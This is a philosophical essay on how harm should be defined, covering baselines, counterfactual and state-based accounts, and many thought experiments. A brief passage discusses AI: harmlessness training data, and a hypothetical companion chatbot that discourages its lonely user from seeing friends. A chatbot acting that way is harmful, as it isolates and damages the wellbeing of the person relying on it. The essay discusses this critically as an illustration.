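# Accounts of Harm and the Baseline Problem

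## What an account of harm has to explain

Harm is a basic concept in ethics, medicine and law, but philosophers do not agree on how to define it. An account of harm tries to define it by stating the conditions under which an event, such as an action, an illness or a falling branch, harms a person. Most accounts compare how the person actually fares with how she fares in some other situation, which Immerman calls the baseline in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*.

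The same act can look harmful or harmless depending on the baseline. In *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a chapter of their book on bioethics, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) describe a sick child whose doctor prescribes a full dose of a medicine, but an inattentive pharmacist supplies only a partial dose. The child improves. She is better off than she was before she took the medicine, and better off than she would have been without it, but worse off than she would have been on the full dose. DeGrazia and Millum judge that the error harmed her, and most people would probably agree, even though she is worse off on only one of the three comparisons.

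The comparisons can also diverge in the opposite direction. In another of their cases, an unconscious man, Suraj, will lose a leg unless a surgeon amputates his infected toe. The amputation leaves him worse off than he was a moment earlier but better off than he would otherwise have been. An account of when an event harms a person has to say which comparison counts, or explain how harm can be defined without one.

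### Rules that rely on the word

Much of ordinary morality presupposes an account of harm. DeGrazia and Millum think the principle of nonmaleficence, which forbids harming others without justification, has a better claim to be self-evident than any other general principle of ethics. But someone can accept this principle without knowing what it forbids, because it does not define harm. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston cites John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. The amount of liberty this principle protects depends on what counts as harm. Suppose Jill outperforms Al in a calculus class, and as a result he does not get the letter of recommendation he wanted. If that is a harm to Al, Mill's principle by itself does not rule out interference with honest competition.

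Jones notes in *The Hippocratic Oath III* that medicine's rule "first do no harm" is widely regarded as Hippocratic. If the rule banned every injury, it would forbid surgery. *First do no harm* (Abbasi, 2019) calls the oath impossible for a different reason, citing a study by Maria Panagioti and colleagues that put the prevalence of harm across medical care settings at 12%, about half of it preventable. Researchers have to decide what counts as harm before they can measure its prevalence. A hospital that looked only for patients who deteriorated would miss the child with the partial dose, because she got better.

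AI developers have adopted the same vocabulary. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at Anthropic on human judgments about pairs of responses. They wrote that defining "helpful" and "harmless" was not their goal, and they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words themselves. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model into misbehaving, for instance by helping to plan a bank robbery, and at each step picked the more harmful of two responses. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, sorted the workers' prompts into ten topics. Most prompts dealt with something racist, violent or illegal, but one cluster held questions with no evident connection to harm, such as whether time only flows forward. The method also records only which response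 a worker judged more harmful, not whether either response harms anyone.

Anthropic still officially aims for harmlessness, and its *Alignment* page describes the team's task as making sure that future models remain "helpful, honest, and harmless". *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists physical, psychological, financial and societal harms, along with considerations such as severity and reversibility that affect how much weight each should get. The list doesn't explain what makes something a harm. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, complain that work on security and AI invokes harm everywhere but rarely defines it precisely enough for serious analysis. They propose a larger and better organised taxonomy.

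In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) say that an AI companion, such as a chatbot that someone treats as a friend or partner, causes harm if it leaves its user or other people worse off overall than they would have been in at least one of two situations. In the first, the companion doesn't exist, and in the second, it is more responsibly designed. Suppose a chatbot eases a man's loneliness but discourages him from seeing his friends. He could be better off than with no chatbot but worse off than with a more responsibly designed one, and the definition would count that as harm. Knox and colleagues also say that a failure to benefit is not a harm. The two positions seem hard to reconcile without a further rule, because a company that could have built a more beneficial companion but didn't has also left its users worse off than they would have been in the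 second situation.

### The distinctions

Harm is the bad condition or loss a person suffers, and harming is the act or event that causes it. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, thinks writers should separate the two more often, and a case of Immerman's shows why. A patient has a disease that makes him feel steadily worse, and his doctor's treatment slows the decline without stopping it. The patient suffers harm throughout, but the disease does the harming and the treatment helps him. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, instead call any event that harms someone "a harm" to her, just as an event that surprises her is a surprise. Ben Bradley, whose 2012 paper "Doing Away with Harm" set the terms for much of the later debate, makes a related distinction. Pain is intrinsically harmful because being in pain is itself bad for the person, while smoking is extrinsically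 harmful because of what it leads to. The main accounts concern extrinsic harm.

An event can harm a person in one respect, which philosophers call pro tanto harm, without harming her overall. Immerman imagines someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, causing her to fall and skin her knee. The push harmed her in one respect but not overall, because it saved her life. Similarly, an operation that restores a patient's sight but leaves an ugly scar harms the patient in one respect but not overall. Because of this distinction, authors who seem to disagree may be defining different things. Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, states the counterfactual comparative account as a theory of overall harm, whereas Zhou takes both that account and its causal rival to be about harm in one respect.

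Harming someone is also different from wronging her. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* quotes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who holds that one person wrongs another when he violates her right without justification or excuse. DeGrazia and Millum accept that Jill harms Al but deny that she does anything wrong. They also allow that a person can be wronged without being harmed, since killing a man who is about to die anyway may violate his rights even if it does not, on balance, make him worse off. Hanna and Bradley both warn against building wrongness into the definition of harm. Such a definition would exclude the harm done by earthquakes and the harm done to an attacker in justified self-defence. Bradley adds that a falling boulder harms the person under it in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it.

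Calling someone better or worse off compares levels of well-being, meaning how well her life goes for her. Theories of well-being disagree about whether the level depends on pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as health and friendship, but most of the debate about harm can treat it as a number without settling that dispute. If *w*(actual) is the person's level given the event and *w*(baseline) is her level in the situation of comparison, then on a simple comparative account the event harms her when *w*(actual) < *w*(baseline), and the size of the harm is *w*(baseline) − *w*(actual). For example, the sick child might be at 4 before she takes the medicine and at 6 after the partial dose, when she would have reached 9 on the full dose and 3 on no medicine. The partial dose then gives a gain of 2 compared with her earlier level, a loss of 3 compared with the full dose,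 and a gain of 3 compared with no medicine. DeGrazia and Millum use this point about size as an argument. Nobody can say how bad the partial dose was for the child without knowing how she would have done on the full one.

The last two of those comparisons rest on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Hanna adopts the standard analysis, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone, and the nearest worlds are those most similar to the actual one. "If *p* had been the case, *q* would have been" is true if and only if *q* is true in the nearest possible world where *p* is true. (If several worlds tie for nearest, *q* must be true in all of them.) So to find out how a person would have fared without an event, we look at how they fare in the nearest world where it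 doesn't happen. According to Lewis, in most contexts we assume that the past does not depend on what happens later, so the child in that world is just as ill and has the same prescription.

Even on this analysis, the result depends on which event is in question. If the event is the pharmacist's mistake, then in the nearest world without it she fills the prescription correctly, and the child does better. If the event is her supplying any medicine at all, the nearest world without it may be one where the child goes home with nothing and does worse. DeGrazia and Millum reach their verdict by asking about "the absence of the error", which makes the mistake the event in question.

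### The main accounts

The *counterfactual comparative account* holds that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Immerman calls it the most popular account of harm. The *temporal account* holds that an event harms a person if and only if it leaves her worse off than she was before. The *causal account* holds that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be in a bad state. Versions of the causal account differ on what makes a state bad. A *non-comparative account* is a causal account on which the state is bad in itself, as pain is, regardless of the alternatives.

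Several authors depart from these ideas. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) combines two of them, so that either being worse off than before or being badly off can constitute harm. Johansson and Risberg say that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely, and they decline to analyse "adversely affect" further. Immerman keeps the comparison but changes the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the person. Bradley concludes that ethics would do better without the notion of harm.

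### What a good account must do

Bradley reached that conclusion after testing the existing accounts against seven conditions, which Rabenberg (2015) sets out and examines in *Harm*. The first is that an account should fit the data, meaning it should imply that there is harm where there evidently is some and no harm where there evidently is none. It would count heavily against a theory if it implied that killing someone is normally harmless to her. Most of the literature consists of attempts to show, with invented cases, that one account or another fails this condition.

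Two more conditions are that harm should be worth caring about when a person deliberates about her own interests, and that it should be the sort of thing moral restrictions could sensibly be about. Rabenberg is wary of both because, if they require every harm to be weighty, minor harms would not count as harms. He accepts the moral condition if it requires only that there be some moral reason against harming, which other considerations can outweigh. Anything stronger seems hard to reconcile with another of Bradley's conditions, that an account should not presuppose that harming is wrong. Hanna makes a similar point, that an account of harm need not settle by itself how much each harm matters, because theories of well-being, desert and rights may have to supply part of the answer.

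An account should also be neutral between theories of well-being. People who disagree about whether pleasure is the only good should still be able to agree that the pharmacist harmed the child, and if an account assumed one side's theory, the other side would reject it for reasons unrelated to harm. But a neutral account often cannot determine by itself whether someone was harmed. Johansson and Risberg mention a person who loses a job that was pointless for her to keep. Whether the loss harmed her depends on what the job was worth to her, and answering that requires a theory of well-being.

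The remaining conditions are that an account should allow for harm to different sorts of beings, including infants and animals, and that it should identify what all harms have in common. The last condition separates an account from a taxonomy, since a list such as Khan and Prithula's may be complete and useful without explaining why its entries belong on it.

Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply the conditions. Bradley did not claim that his list was complete, and Rabenberg treats such conditions as guidelines rather than constraints. Part of the problem, as Johansson and Risberg point out, is that authors often leave unclear whether they are analysing the word "harm", the concept, or harm itself. DeGrazia and Millum say they want a definition that captures the part of ordinary usage that matters for ethics, and to get it they will deny that some intuitively harmful events are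 harms. Hanna is cautious about cases for a different reason, which is that the worst harms come to mind most easily and people more readily call an act harmful when they think it wrong. These tendencies make a single counterexample weaker evidence than it looks, particularly when the harm is slight or the agent is a villain.

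## Harm as being worse off than otherwise

The counterfactual comparative account takes as its baseline the nearest possible world in which the event, *e*, does not occur. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, state it together with its measure:

harm of *e* = *w*(nearest world without *e*) − *w*(actual)

A positive number is a harm, a negative number is a benefit, and zero is neither. Here *w* is the total value, for her, of everything in her life, so the formula measures overall harm, which includes both the pain she feels a moment after the event and a pleasure she misses forty years later.

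Suppose a cyclist dies in a crash at 20, and each year of her life was worth 1 to her, for a total of 20. If she would otherwise have lived to 80 at the same level, her life in the nearest world without the crash is worth 80, and the crash harmed her by 80 − 20 = 60. If a heart defect would have killed her at 25 anyway, the harm was only 5. If she would instead have lived another ten years in agony, each worth −1, her life in the nearest world is worth 10. The harm is then 10 − 20 = −10, which means that dying benefited her by 10.

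We can also ask whether an act that no one has yet done would harm someone. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, takes the example of your escaping from a North Korean labour camp. We should find the nearest world where you escape, then compare your life there with your life in the world closest to that one where you don't escape and are still a prisoner. Comparing your life as an escapee with your actual life would be no use, because you were never actually in a camp.

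### The case for the account

Johansson and Risberg list Derek Parfit, David Boonin, Justin Klocksiem and Neil Feit among the philosophers who hold this view. Ben Bradley also held it before he abandoned the notion of harm. The view is appealing partly because it is simple. As Carlson puts the underlying intuition, to harm someone is to make a difference for the worse.

The harm of death is probably the best argument for the counterfactual comparative account. Someone who dies painlessly in her sleep never enters a state that feels bad, so an account that defines harm as being in such a state has trouble explaining why her death was so terrible. The counterfactual comparative account can explain this, because missing forty good years lowers the total well-being in her life, just as suffering does. Feit (2023), in *Bad Things*, argues that the account explains both kinds of harm in the same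 way. Falling down the stairs usually harms a person by causing pain, and missing a promotion may harm her by depriving her of something good, but in both cases she is worse off than she would have been.

Feit also addresses the old puzzle of when death harms the person who dies. He thinks it harms her after she has died, because the dead have a well-being level of zero. In each of the sixty years after the crash, the cyclist's level is 0 when it would have been 1, and these yearly losses add up to the 60 that the formula gives. Feit grants that this view of the dead is controversial and offers some fallback positions.

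Pitcovski and Peet call this the only account on offer that can deal with losses such as death. Johansson and Risberg think that their own view and several versions of the causal account can too. So death counts heavily against the view that harm requires an intrinsically bad state, but less clearly against the other alternatives.

The account has other attractions. It allows for degrees of harm without any additional principles. The same subtraction also measures benefit, which Feit describes as the opposite end of a single continuum from harm. The account is also neutral about well-being. Feit believes that plants cannot be harmed, but he points out that someone who thinks plants have a minimal level of well-being could accept his theory of harm and disagree with him only about plants. And since the formula doesn't include intentions or wrongdoing, it applies to lightning strikes as well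 as assaults.

Critics have mostly attacked the account with counterexamples. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) replies to five objections, including those about losses that would have happened anyway, failures to benefit, and acts that decide who will exist. He relies heavily on the context-sensitivity of counterfactuals. "What would have happened otherwise" can refer to different worlds depending on what the speakers have in mind, as it did with the sick child, whose partial dose people might compare with a full dose or with none. If claims about harm vary with context in the same way, an apparent counterexample may just involve a comparison that nobody had in mind. Carlson is uneasy that Klocksiem lets the agent's intentions help settle which world is relevant, since one might think that whether you have suffered a harm depends mainly on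 facts about you.

### Events that only indicate a loss

Sometimes a person would have been better off if an event had not happened, even though the event has no effect on their well-being. Johansson and Risberg imagine a being, O, who is omniscient by its very nature. Robin feels intense pain, which immediately causes O to believe that he is in pain. If O had not formed that belief, it would have been because Robin felt no pain. Robin would have been better off without the belief, so the account implies that the belief harms him and, by the formula, exactly as much as the pain does. That can't be right, because the belief is only a sign of the pain.

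Ordinary signs are easier to deal with. Suppose a thermometer shows that a child has a fever. On the usual way of assessing counterfactuals, she would still have been ill if it had shown a normal temperature. We keep the past as it was, so in the nearest world the child is just as ill and the thermometer is faulty. A counterfactual that revises the past to fit a change in the present is called a backtracking counterfactual. A defender who refuses to backtrack can deny that thermometer readings and blood tests harm anyone. But this reply fails for O. An essentially omniscient being cannot be ignorant of anything, so Robin's pain is absent from every possible world without O's belief.

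A defender could deny that such a being is possible, but it seems that a theory of harm should not depend on a question in theology. She could also accept the odd verdict, on the grounds that nobody will ever meet O. This commits her to less, but she then cannot explain why the pain harms Robin and the belief does not, since his well-being depends on both.

The example is far-fetched, but the gap it exposes seems real. In *Explaining Harm*, Pitcovski (2022) credits the account with handling death and events that constitute a harm instead of causing one, but he thinks it fails because some intrinsically bad states that depend on an event contribute nothing to how harmful the event is. The natural repair is to add that the event must cause the loss, which moves the view towards the causal account. Johansson and Risberg doubt that causation is quite the right relation either. They suggest that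 a reciter's mediocre performance makes a poetry reading aesthetically worse but doesn't cause it to be worse, because the performance is part of what the reading's value consists in.

### Whether harm would still matter

Carlson's main objection is about the role of harm in deciding what to do. He regards it as a platitude that we have reason to avoid harms and pursue benefits. More precisely, if one of two available acts would benefit you and the other would not, you have a self-interested reason to choose the first. Likewise, if one would harm you and the other would not, you have a reason to choose the one that would not. These reasons don't have to be decisive.

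Carlson then describes a game of darts. Board 1 pays $1,000, and a thin ring around it pays $1,200. Board 2 pays $100, and a miss pays nothing. You are good enough to hit either board on purpose, but not the ring. He stipulates that if you hit board 1, your dart would otherwise have landed in the ring, and that if you hit board 2, it would otherwise have missed everything.

He adds a case without any agent, to test the parallel principle about which outcomes a person has reason to prefer. A machine selects one of two coins and tosses it. Coin 1 pays you $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails, while coin 2 costs you $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails. Whichever coin lands tails, the same coin would otherwise have landed heads. If we count each dollar as one unit of well-being, the account gives these results:

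| Event | What you get | What you would have got otherwise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You hit board 1 | $1,000 | $1,200 | Harm of 200 |
| You hit board 2 | $100 | $0 | Benefit of 100 |
| Coin 1 lands tails | $1,000 | $2,000 | Harm of 1,000 |
| Coin 2 lands tails | −$1,000 | −$2,000 | Benefit of 1,000 |

If the platitude is true, you have a reason to aim at board 2. But you plainly have no such reason, and no reason to hope for tails on coin 2 rather than on coin 1.

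Carlson considers several replies. One is to say only that the dart might have landed in the ring, not that it would have. Then hitting board 1 neither harms nor benefits you, but hitting board 2 still benefits you, so the conflict remains. Another is to compare each act with the best alternative open to the agent. This gives the right answer about darts, but it wrongly implies that a person who kindly gives a stranger $1,000 harms her if he could have given $2,000. Klocksiem's appeal to context doesn't resolve the conflict either. Most of us probably compare board 1 with board 2 and forget about the ring, but Carlson can describe people who think about the ring when they assess board 1 and about a miss when they assess board 2. In their context the account gives the same results as before, and they still have no reason to aim at board 2.

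In work from 2019, Feit responds by giving harm a more limited role in moral theory than philosophers usually do. This fits his view that people sometimes harm others by failing to benefit them, since it would be strange if every such harm were as morally serious as an assault. In *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023), Anna Folland treats this as the most elaborate defence of its kind and argues that it fails.

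The dispute has continued over a related condition. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg hold that if one of an agent's options would harm her and another would benefit her, the harmful option cannot be far better for her than the beneficial one. They argue that the counterfactual comparative account violates this condition. (The account also seems to violate it in Darts, where board 1 leaves you $900 better off than board 2.) Feit objected that their argument relies on questionable backtracking. He also argued that defenders of the account can reject the condition if they recognise plural harm, in which several events together harm a person although none of them does so alone. An act that benefits someone on its own might still belong to a group of events that harms her. Carlson and colleagues reply that neither objection works.

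Both of Carlson's cases depend on giving each option its own baseline. A dart player who wants to do well should compare $1,000 with $100, and the account allows her to do so. She goes wrong only if she ignores the amounts and chooses by the labels "harm" and "benefit". Carlson notes that this result would be acceptable on Alastair Norcross's view that facts about harm are just facts about the relative values of outcomes and make no distinctive contribution to our reasons. A consequentialist can probably accept that. Someone who believes in the principle of nonmaleficence would be conceding much more, because following that principle means acting on the label.

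### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

The formula also assumes there is a definite level of well-being the person would have had. Pitcovski and Peet begin with a case where there isn't one. Ruth is driving in the woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction. If it lands heads, she will turn right and very likely find treasure. If it lands tails, she will turn left, where a gang will very likely kidnap and enslave her. She dies before she gets there. The worlds where she lives and tosses heads are just as close to the actual world as those where she lives and tosses tails. If the rest of her life is worth 5 in the heads worlds and −5 in the tails worlds, her death lies somewhere between a harm of 5 and a benefit of 5, and no fact settles where. Pitcovski and Peet think this is the right thing to say about Ruth and don't find it worrying.

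They think physics creates a much worse version of the problem. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the laws of nature fix only the probabilities of where particles will go. If you let go of a ball, it will almost certainly fall, but there is a minute chance that it will hang in the air. A world where it hangs there has the same past as ours and breaks no law, so it is among the nearest worlds where you let go. Since a counterfactual has to hold in all the nearest worlds, it isn't true that the ball would have fallen if you had let go.

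Suppose a man dies at 20 after a life worth *X*. In three of the nearest worlds where he survives, his life is worth *X* + 2, *X* + 4 and *X* + 6. In a fourth, an unlikely quantum fluctuation damages the pain centre of his brain, he spends the rest of his life in agony, and his life is worth *X* − 10. The value of his death is then indeterminate, ranging from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 10. Almost any event has some bizarre alternative like this, so the account implies that hardly any event determinately harms anyone. This problem would remain even if our own physics were deterministic, as it is on some other interpretations of quantum mechanics, because a world with chancy laws is possible and a genocide there would surely harm its victims.

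Defenders of the account can borrow repairs for the problem of the ball from philosophers who work on counterfactuals. One is to say that a single world is always the nearest, as a brute fact. Another is to require only that a counterfactual hold in most of the nearest worlds. A third, from David Lewis's later work, is to count a world as more distant if it contains a remarkable event of very low probability. All of these repairs make it at least very likely that an ordinary early death is a harm. But if it is a brute fact which world is nearest, nobody could tell which one it was, so, as Pitcovski and Peet point out, nobody could know that a famine had harmed its victims.

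But the repairs give strange results when the improbable event actually happens. Pitcovski and Peet describe Buster, whose life is not worth living and seems unlikely to improve. He jumps off a cliff, and a passerby grabs him. Jeff Bezos is watching, and a freak quantum event in his brain makes him give Buster ten billion dollars, after which Buster's life goes wonderfully. The rescue was a huge benefit to Buster. Yet if he had fallen to his death, the nearest worlds in which someone saved him would be ordinary ones where he got no money and his life stayed bad. The repaired accounts therefore imply that his death would have benefited him too or, on the brute-fact view, that it very likely would have.

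Pitcovski and Peet admit that intuitions about Buster may vary, so they add a case with numbers. A man's life is heading for a total of −100. A process begins that would raise it to +150, but an event *E* stops the process. Then a bizarre quantum event, which could not have happened without *E*, adds 300, and he ends up at +200. He would have had +150 without *E*, so *E* benefited him by 50. Now suppose that *E* had not happened and he had ended up at +150. In the worlds nearest to that one where *E* does happen, the process stops, the quantum event does not occur, and he ends up at −100. So the absence of *E* would have benefited him by 250. The account therefore implies that *E* was good for him and that he would have been worse off without it, but that its absence would have been a greater benefit than *E* was.

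A defender of the account could accept this. The 50 comes from a comparison made from the actual world and the 250 from one made from a world where the man's luck never came, so perhaps we shouldn't expect them to match. Pitcovski and Peet resist that answer because they think it would burden practical reasoning, and they deny that the problem arises only in weird marginal cases. They lean towards rejecting the account, although they worry that no other available account explains the harm of death.

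In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that the usual objections to these accounts have limited force because they concern special cases, and that the accounts go wrong in most standard cases of harm. On all such accounts, an event harms a person only if he would have been better off without the event, or without some state of affairs that it caused. Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases, even leaving quantum physics aside, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that he would not have been. The condition is therefore not met, and the accounts fail to classify these ordinary harms as harms.

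Suppose a man breaks his ankle on the way to a party. If he hadn't, he might have met someone there and been happy with her for forty years, or he might have crashed his car on the way home. If worlds of both sorts are among the nearest, neither counterfactual is true, and it is indeterminate whether the injury left him worse off. Pitcovski and Peet think a defender can reasonably accept this kind of indeterminacy, and not only for Ruth, because they expect the value of most events to be indeterminate to some degree. But if Wingårdh is right, most injuries involve something like Ruth's junction, and a defender who accepts the indeterminacy could not say that broken ankles generally harm people.

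Requiring the man to be better off in most of the nearest worlds would probably restore the ordinary verdict, but it would also produce results like Buster's. Another option is to ask whether he was harmed at a particular time, and Feit has a separate version of the account for this. Had he not fallen, the man would not have been in pain in the minutes that followed, whatever the party might have led to. He was therefore worse off then, even if there is no fact about how his whole life would have gone. This seems a good answer for an injured ankle. It helps less with an early death, because most of the loss lies decades ahead, when the nearest worlds have had the most time to diverge.

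## Harm as being put in a bad state

The man with the broken ankle is in pain, and the pain is bad for him whatever would have happened at the party. On a non-comparative account, that is enough for the injury to count as a harm, so we don't need to know how he felt an hour earlier or how his life would otherwise have gone. But defenders of the account have to say which states are bad in themselves, and they disagree about that.

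### Harman's list

Elizabeth Harman (2004), in *Can we harm and benefit in creating?*, wanted an account of harm that would cover people who owe their existence to the act that makes them suffer. She listed pain, early death, bodily damage and deformity as harms. In *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009), she revised the list and offered it as a sufficient condition, so that one person harms another if he causes her "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death". She suggested that these states are all worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of one's species, which looks like a different kind of baseline.

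A surgeon who saves a patient's life also cuts her open and leaves her in pain, so on this view he harms her. Harman accepts this, but thinks the harm is permissible because the surgeon prevents a greater harm than he causes, and that this explains why surgery is a last resort. Harman adds that there is a strong moral reason against any act that harms someone, and that the act's benefits to that person don't justify it merely by being greater than the harm.

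The philosopher Matthew Hanser raises a harder case as an objection. A patient is legally blind, and the best available operation will leave him with a milder impairment. The doctor causes him to be in that milder state, which is still bad, yet she seems only to have helped him. Harman replies that whether the doctor harms him depends on how the operation works. If a laser cures the original problem but distorts the nerves behind the eye, the doctor has caused a new impairment and has harmed the patient, though justifiably. If she instead scrapes away as much as she safely can of a fatty film over the retina, she has not caused him to be visually impaired, because he already was, and Harman's condition does not count the operation as a harm.

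The reasoning in this reply also applies to an angry man in a bar who hits someone with slightly impaired sight and makes the impairment worse. He hasn't caused his victim to be visually impaired either, but he has plainly harmed him. Harman therefore suggests a further sufficient condition, that one harms someone by causing her to be in a particular bad state "rather than in a better state". This gives the right verdict on both the doctor and the angry man, but only by comparing states. That is a problem for anyone who wants a complete definition of harm without comparisons, but not for Harman, who never claimed that her list covered every case of harm.

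Rabenberg thinks Harman's view still implies that there is harm in cases where there is none. In one example, your arm has been torn off, and a wizard of limited skill conjures up a new one that often goes numb and hurts when you raise it above your head. The wizard has put you in a new bad state, but Rabenberg says that he has not harmed you. Harman could treat the arm's pain as she treats the damage from the laser, as a new harm in one respect that is justified because a greater harm is removed. Although it may be ungracious to say that the wizard harmed you, this seems to me a reasonable account of the pain.

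### Gold from the sky

In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), Seana Shiffrin criticizes the list for a different reason. Many harms don't affect a person's health, and she doubts that a list of health defects captures what is harmful about rape. She wants a theory that explains what poor health has in common with other harms. Her own theory starts from an asymmetry between harm and benefit, which she illustrated in her 1999 article "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm".

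A rich man wants to give some of his fortune to the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit or communicate with them, so he flies over the island and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may well admit that he is better off overall.

A rescuer may have to break an unconscious man's arm to save him from drowning. Like the islander, the man didn't consent and ends up better off than he would have been. But the rescuer has done nothing wrong and owes no compensation, while the islander seems to have a fair complaint against his benefactor. Shiffrin concludes that we may often inflict a lesser harm on someone without her consent to spare her a greater one, but not to give her a "pure" benefit, meaning a good that doesn't remove or prevent a harm. She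 thinks that even someone who was glad of such a benefit could demand compensation for the harm that came with it. She also mentions a weaker version of the asymmetry, on which a benefit can justify inflicting a harm, but must be larger than a prevented harm would have to be.

The counterfactual comparative account allows that the gold harmed the islander in one respect. But it measures his gain and the drowning man's gain by the same subtraction, so it gives no reason to treat them differently. A defender could reply that a life is worth more than a cube of gold, and Shiffrin concedes that the idea of a harm and a benefit of comparable size is obscure. Or the defender could appeal to autonomy: we shouldn't impose benefits on people who haven't asked for them. Shiffrin doubts that this is the whole explanation. She borrows a case from T. M. Scanlon, in which people would rather build a religious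 monument than eat properly. Donors may reasonably offer them food and decline to pay for the monument. The donors know what the recipients want and are free to give as they like, yet relieving hunger still seems to have priority.

### Harm as opposition to the will

Shiffrin explains harm as a condition that conflicts seriously with a person's will, or that leaves a wide gap between her will and her experience, life or circumstances. Someone in pain has to undergo an experience she doesn't want, and a disability can stop a person from doing what she has set out to do. Lacking an extra $5 million doesn't usually alienate a comfortable person from her life in this way.

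A defender of the theory can deny that Jill harmed Al by outperforming him in calculus, because someone who willingly enters a competition has accepted that he might lose. The theory also makes harm depend on a person's surroundings. Shiffrin suggests that deafness, often a harm in a mostly hearing community, may have been a much smaller one, or none, on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where hearing and deaf people alike widely used sign language.

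Rabenberg attacks the theory from both directions. He argues first that a conflict with the will isn't necessary for harm:

- Mice probably have no wills, but people can certainly harm them.
- If I break your arm while you are unconscious and then restore it before you wake, I have harmed you, although your will never came into it.
- Masochists harm themselves in ways that they fully endorse.
- Bob is so depressed that he wants nothing at all. Breaking his arm still harms him.

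He then argues that such a conflict isn't sufficient for harm. A parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud frustrates the child's will but doesn't harm her.

A defender of Shiffrin's theory can answer some of these objections. The unconscious patient is covered if your will includes what you would object to if you were awake. The child in the mud poses little threat to the theory, since Shiffrin requires a serious conflict and says that many of our preferences can go unfulfilled without making our lives foreign to us. Bob is a harder case, because there is nothing he would object to. On animals, Shiffrin says that plants and insects suffer harm only in an extended sense, and that she is looking for the notion that matters most in moral theory. Rabenberg replies that killing and mutilation are central to moral theory and that animals suffer both. I think he is right about that,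 and this is his most serious objection.

### Harm as negative prudential value

In *Harm as negative prudential value*, De Villiers-Botha tries to keep what is attractive in Shiffrin's theory without restricting harm to creatures with a rational will. Something has negative prudential value for a being if it is bad for that being from its own point of view. A mouse's attempt to escape is enough for us to say that being eaten has negative prudential value for it, even if it has formed no view about being eaten.

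The final definition has three clauses. An event or state of affairs harms a being if and only if one of these conditions holds:

1. The being knows about it, and it has significant negative prudential value for the being.
2. The being will find out about it, and it will then have such value.
3. It would have such value if the being knew about it or were able to make the relevant judgement, given the being's "prudential constitution", which is everything in its evolution, development and culture that leads it to value some things and not others.

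The third clause covers a severely cognitively impaired man whom researchers exploit without causing him any discomfort. It also covers Rabenberg's unconscious patient and probably Bob, provided we may consider what he would mind if he were well enough to mind anything. The clause relies on a counterfactual about what someone would value, not on a comparison between two levels of well-being.

The definition also distinguishes harm from low well-being. A vegan who unknowingly eats a delicious meal containing animal products suffers harm even while enjoying it. Conversely, a patient who consents to surgery may suffer pain without suffering harm overall, because she values the result more than she minds the pain. De Villiers-Botha concludes that the surgeon does not harm her, whereas Harman says that the surgeon does harm her, but permissibly.

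The drawback is that the account gives great weight to the person's own verdict. If a smoker knows the risks and still values smoking, de Villiers-Botha accepts that smoking is not a harm to him. He would presumably still hate having lung cancer, so the cancer would harm him but the habit that caused it would not. Verdicts can also change after the event. An employee resents her compulsory flu vaccinations, survives a deadly outbreak, and decides they weren't a harm after all. De Villiers-Botha thinks the employee can correct her earlier judgement in this way. That is plausible if she has learned something about vaccines, but less so if only her attitude has changed.

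### Losses that leave nobody badly off

Suppose an assassin gives a sleeping man a drug that kills him painlessly. Once he is dead, he no longer exists, so he cannot be in a bad state. Hanser takes this to show that no theory based on states can explain the harm of death.

Harman's list includes death, but listing it doesn't explain why it belongs there. Shiffrin offers more of an explanation. She points out that being mortal is a condition we are in while alive. She also suggests that a person's life may extend beyond her bodily existence, as we seem to assume when we say that someone was harmed after her death by an event that ruined her life's work. If so, death is an extreme version of other harms, because it removes every possibility of carrying out one's will.

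De Villiers-Botha answers more simply that the sleeping man would mind very much if he knew what the assassin was doing, so the third clause applies. This is probably the best non-comparative answer, since it requires neither a felt state nor an afterlife. It also allows that death may not harm someone who is terminally ill and wants to die. But surely the sleeper would mind largely because he would lose the years he expected to have. Although the definition doesn't compare his death with the life he would otherwise have had, his reasons for minding seem to depend on that comparison.

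Theft raises a similar problem. Imagine that a woman wins $10 million in a lottery and a thief takes $1 million of it. She is still rich and healthy, so she is not in a bad state by any ordinary standard. Shiffrin considers a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars, and she denies that he suffers harm. Rabenberg finds this strange. He says the billionaire would surely have suffered some harm if someone had stolen the money, and that whether the loss is a theft or an accident affects only whether anyone wronged him. Rabenberg concludes that the billionaire must also suffer harm when he loses the money by accident. He makes the same point with a case of Hanser's, in which a brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence.

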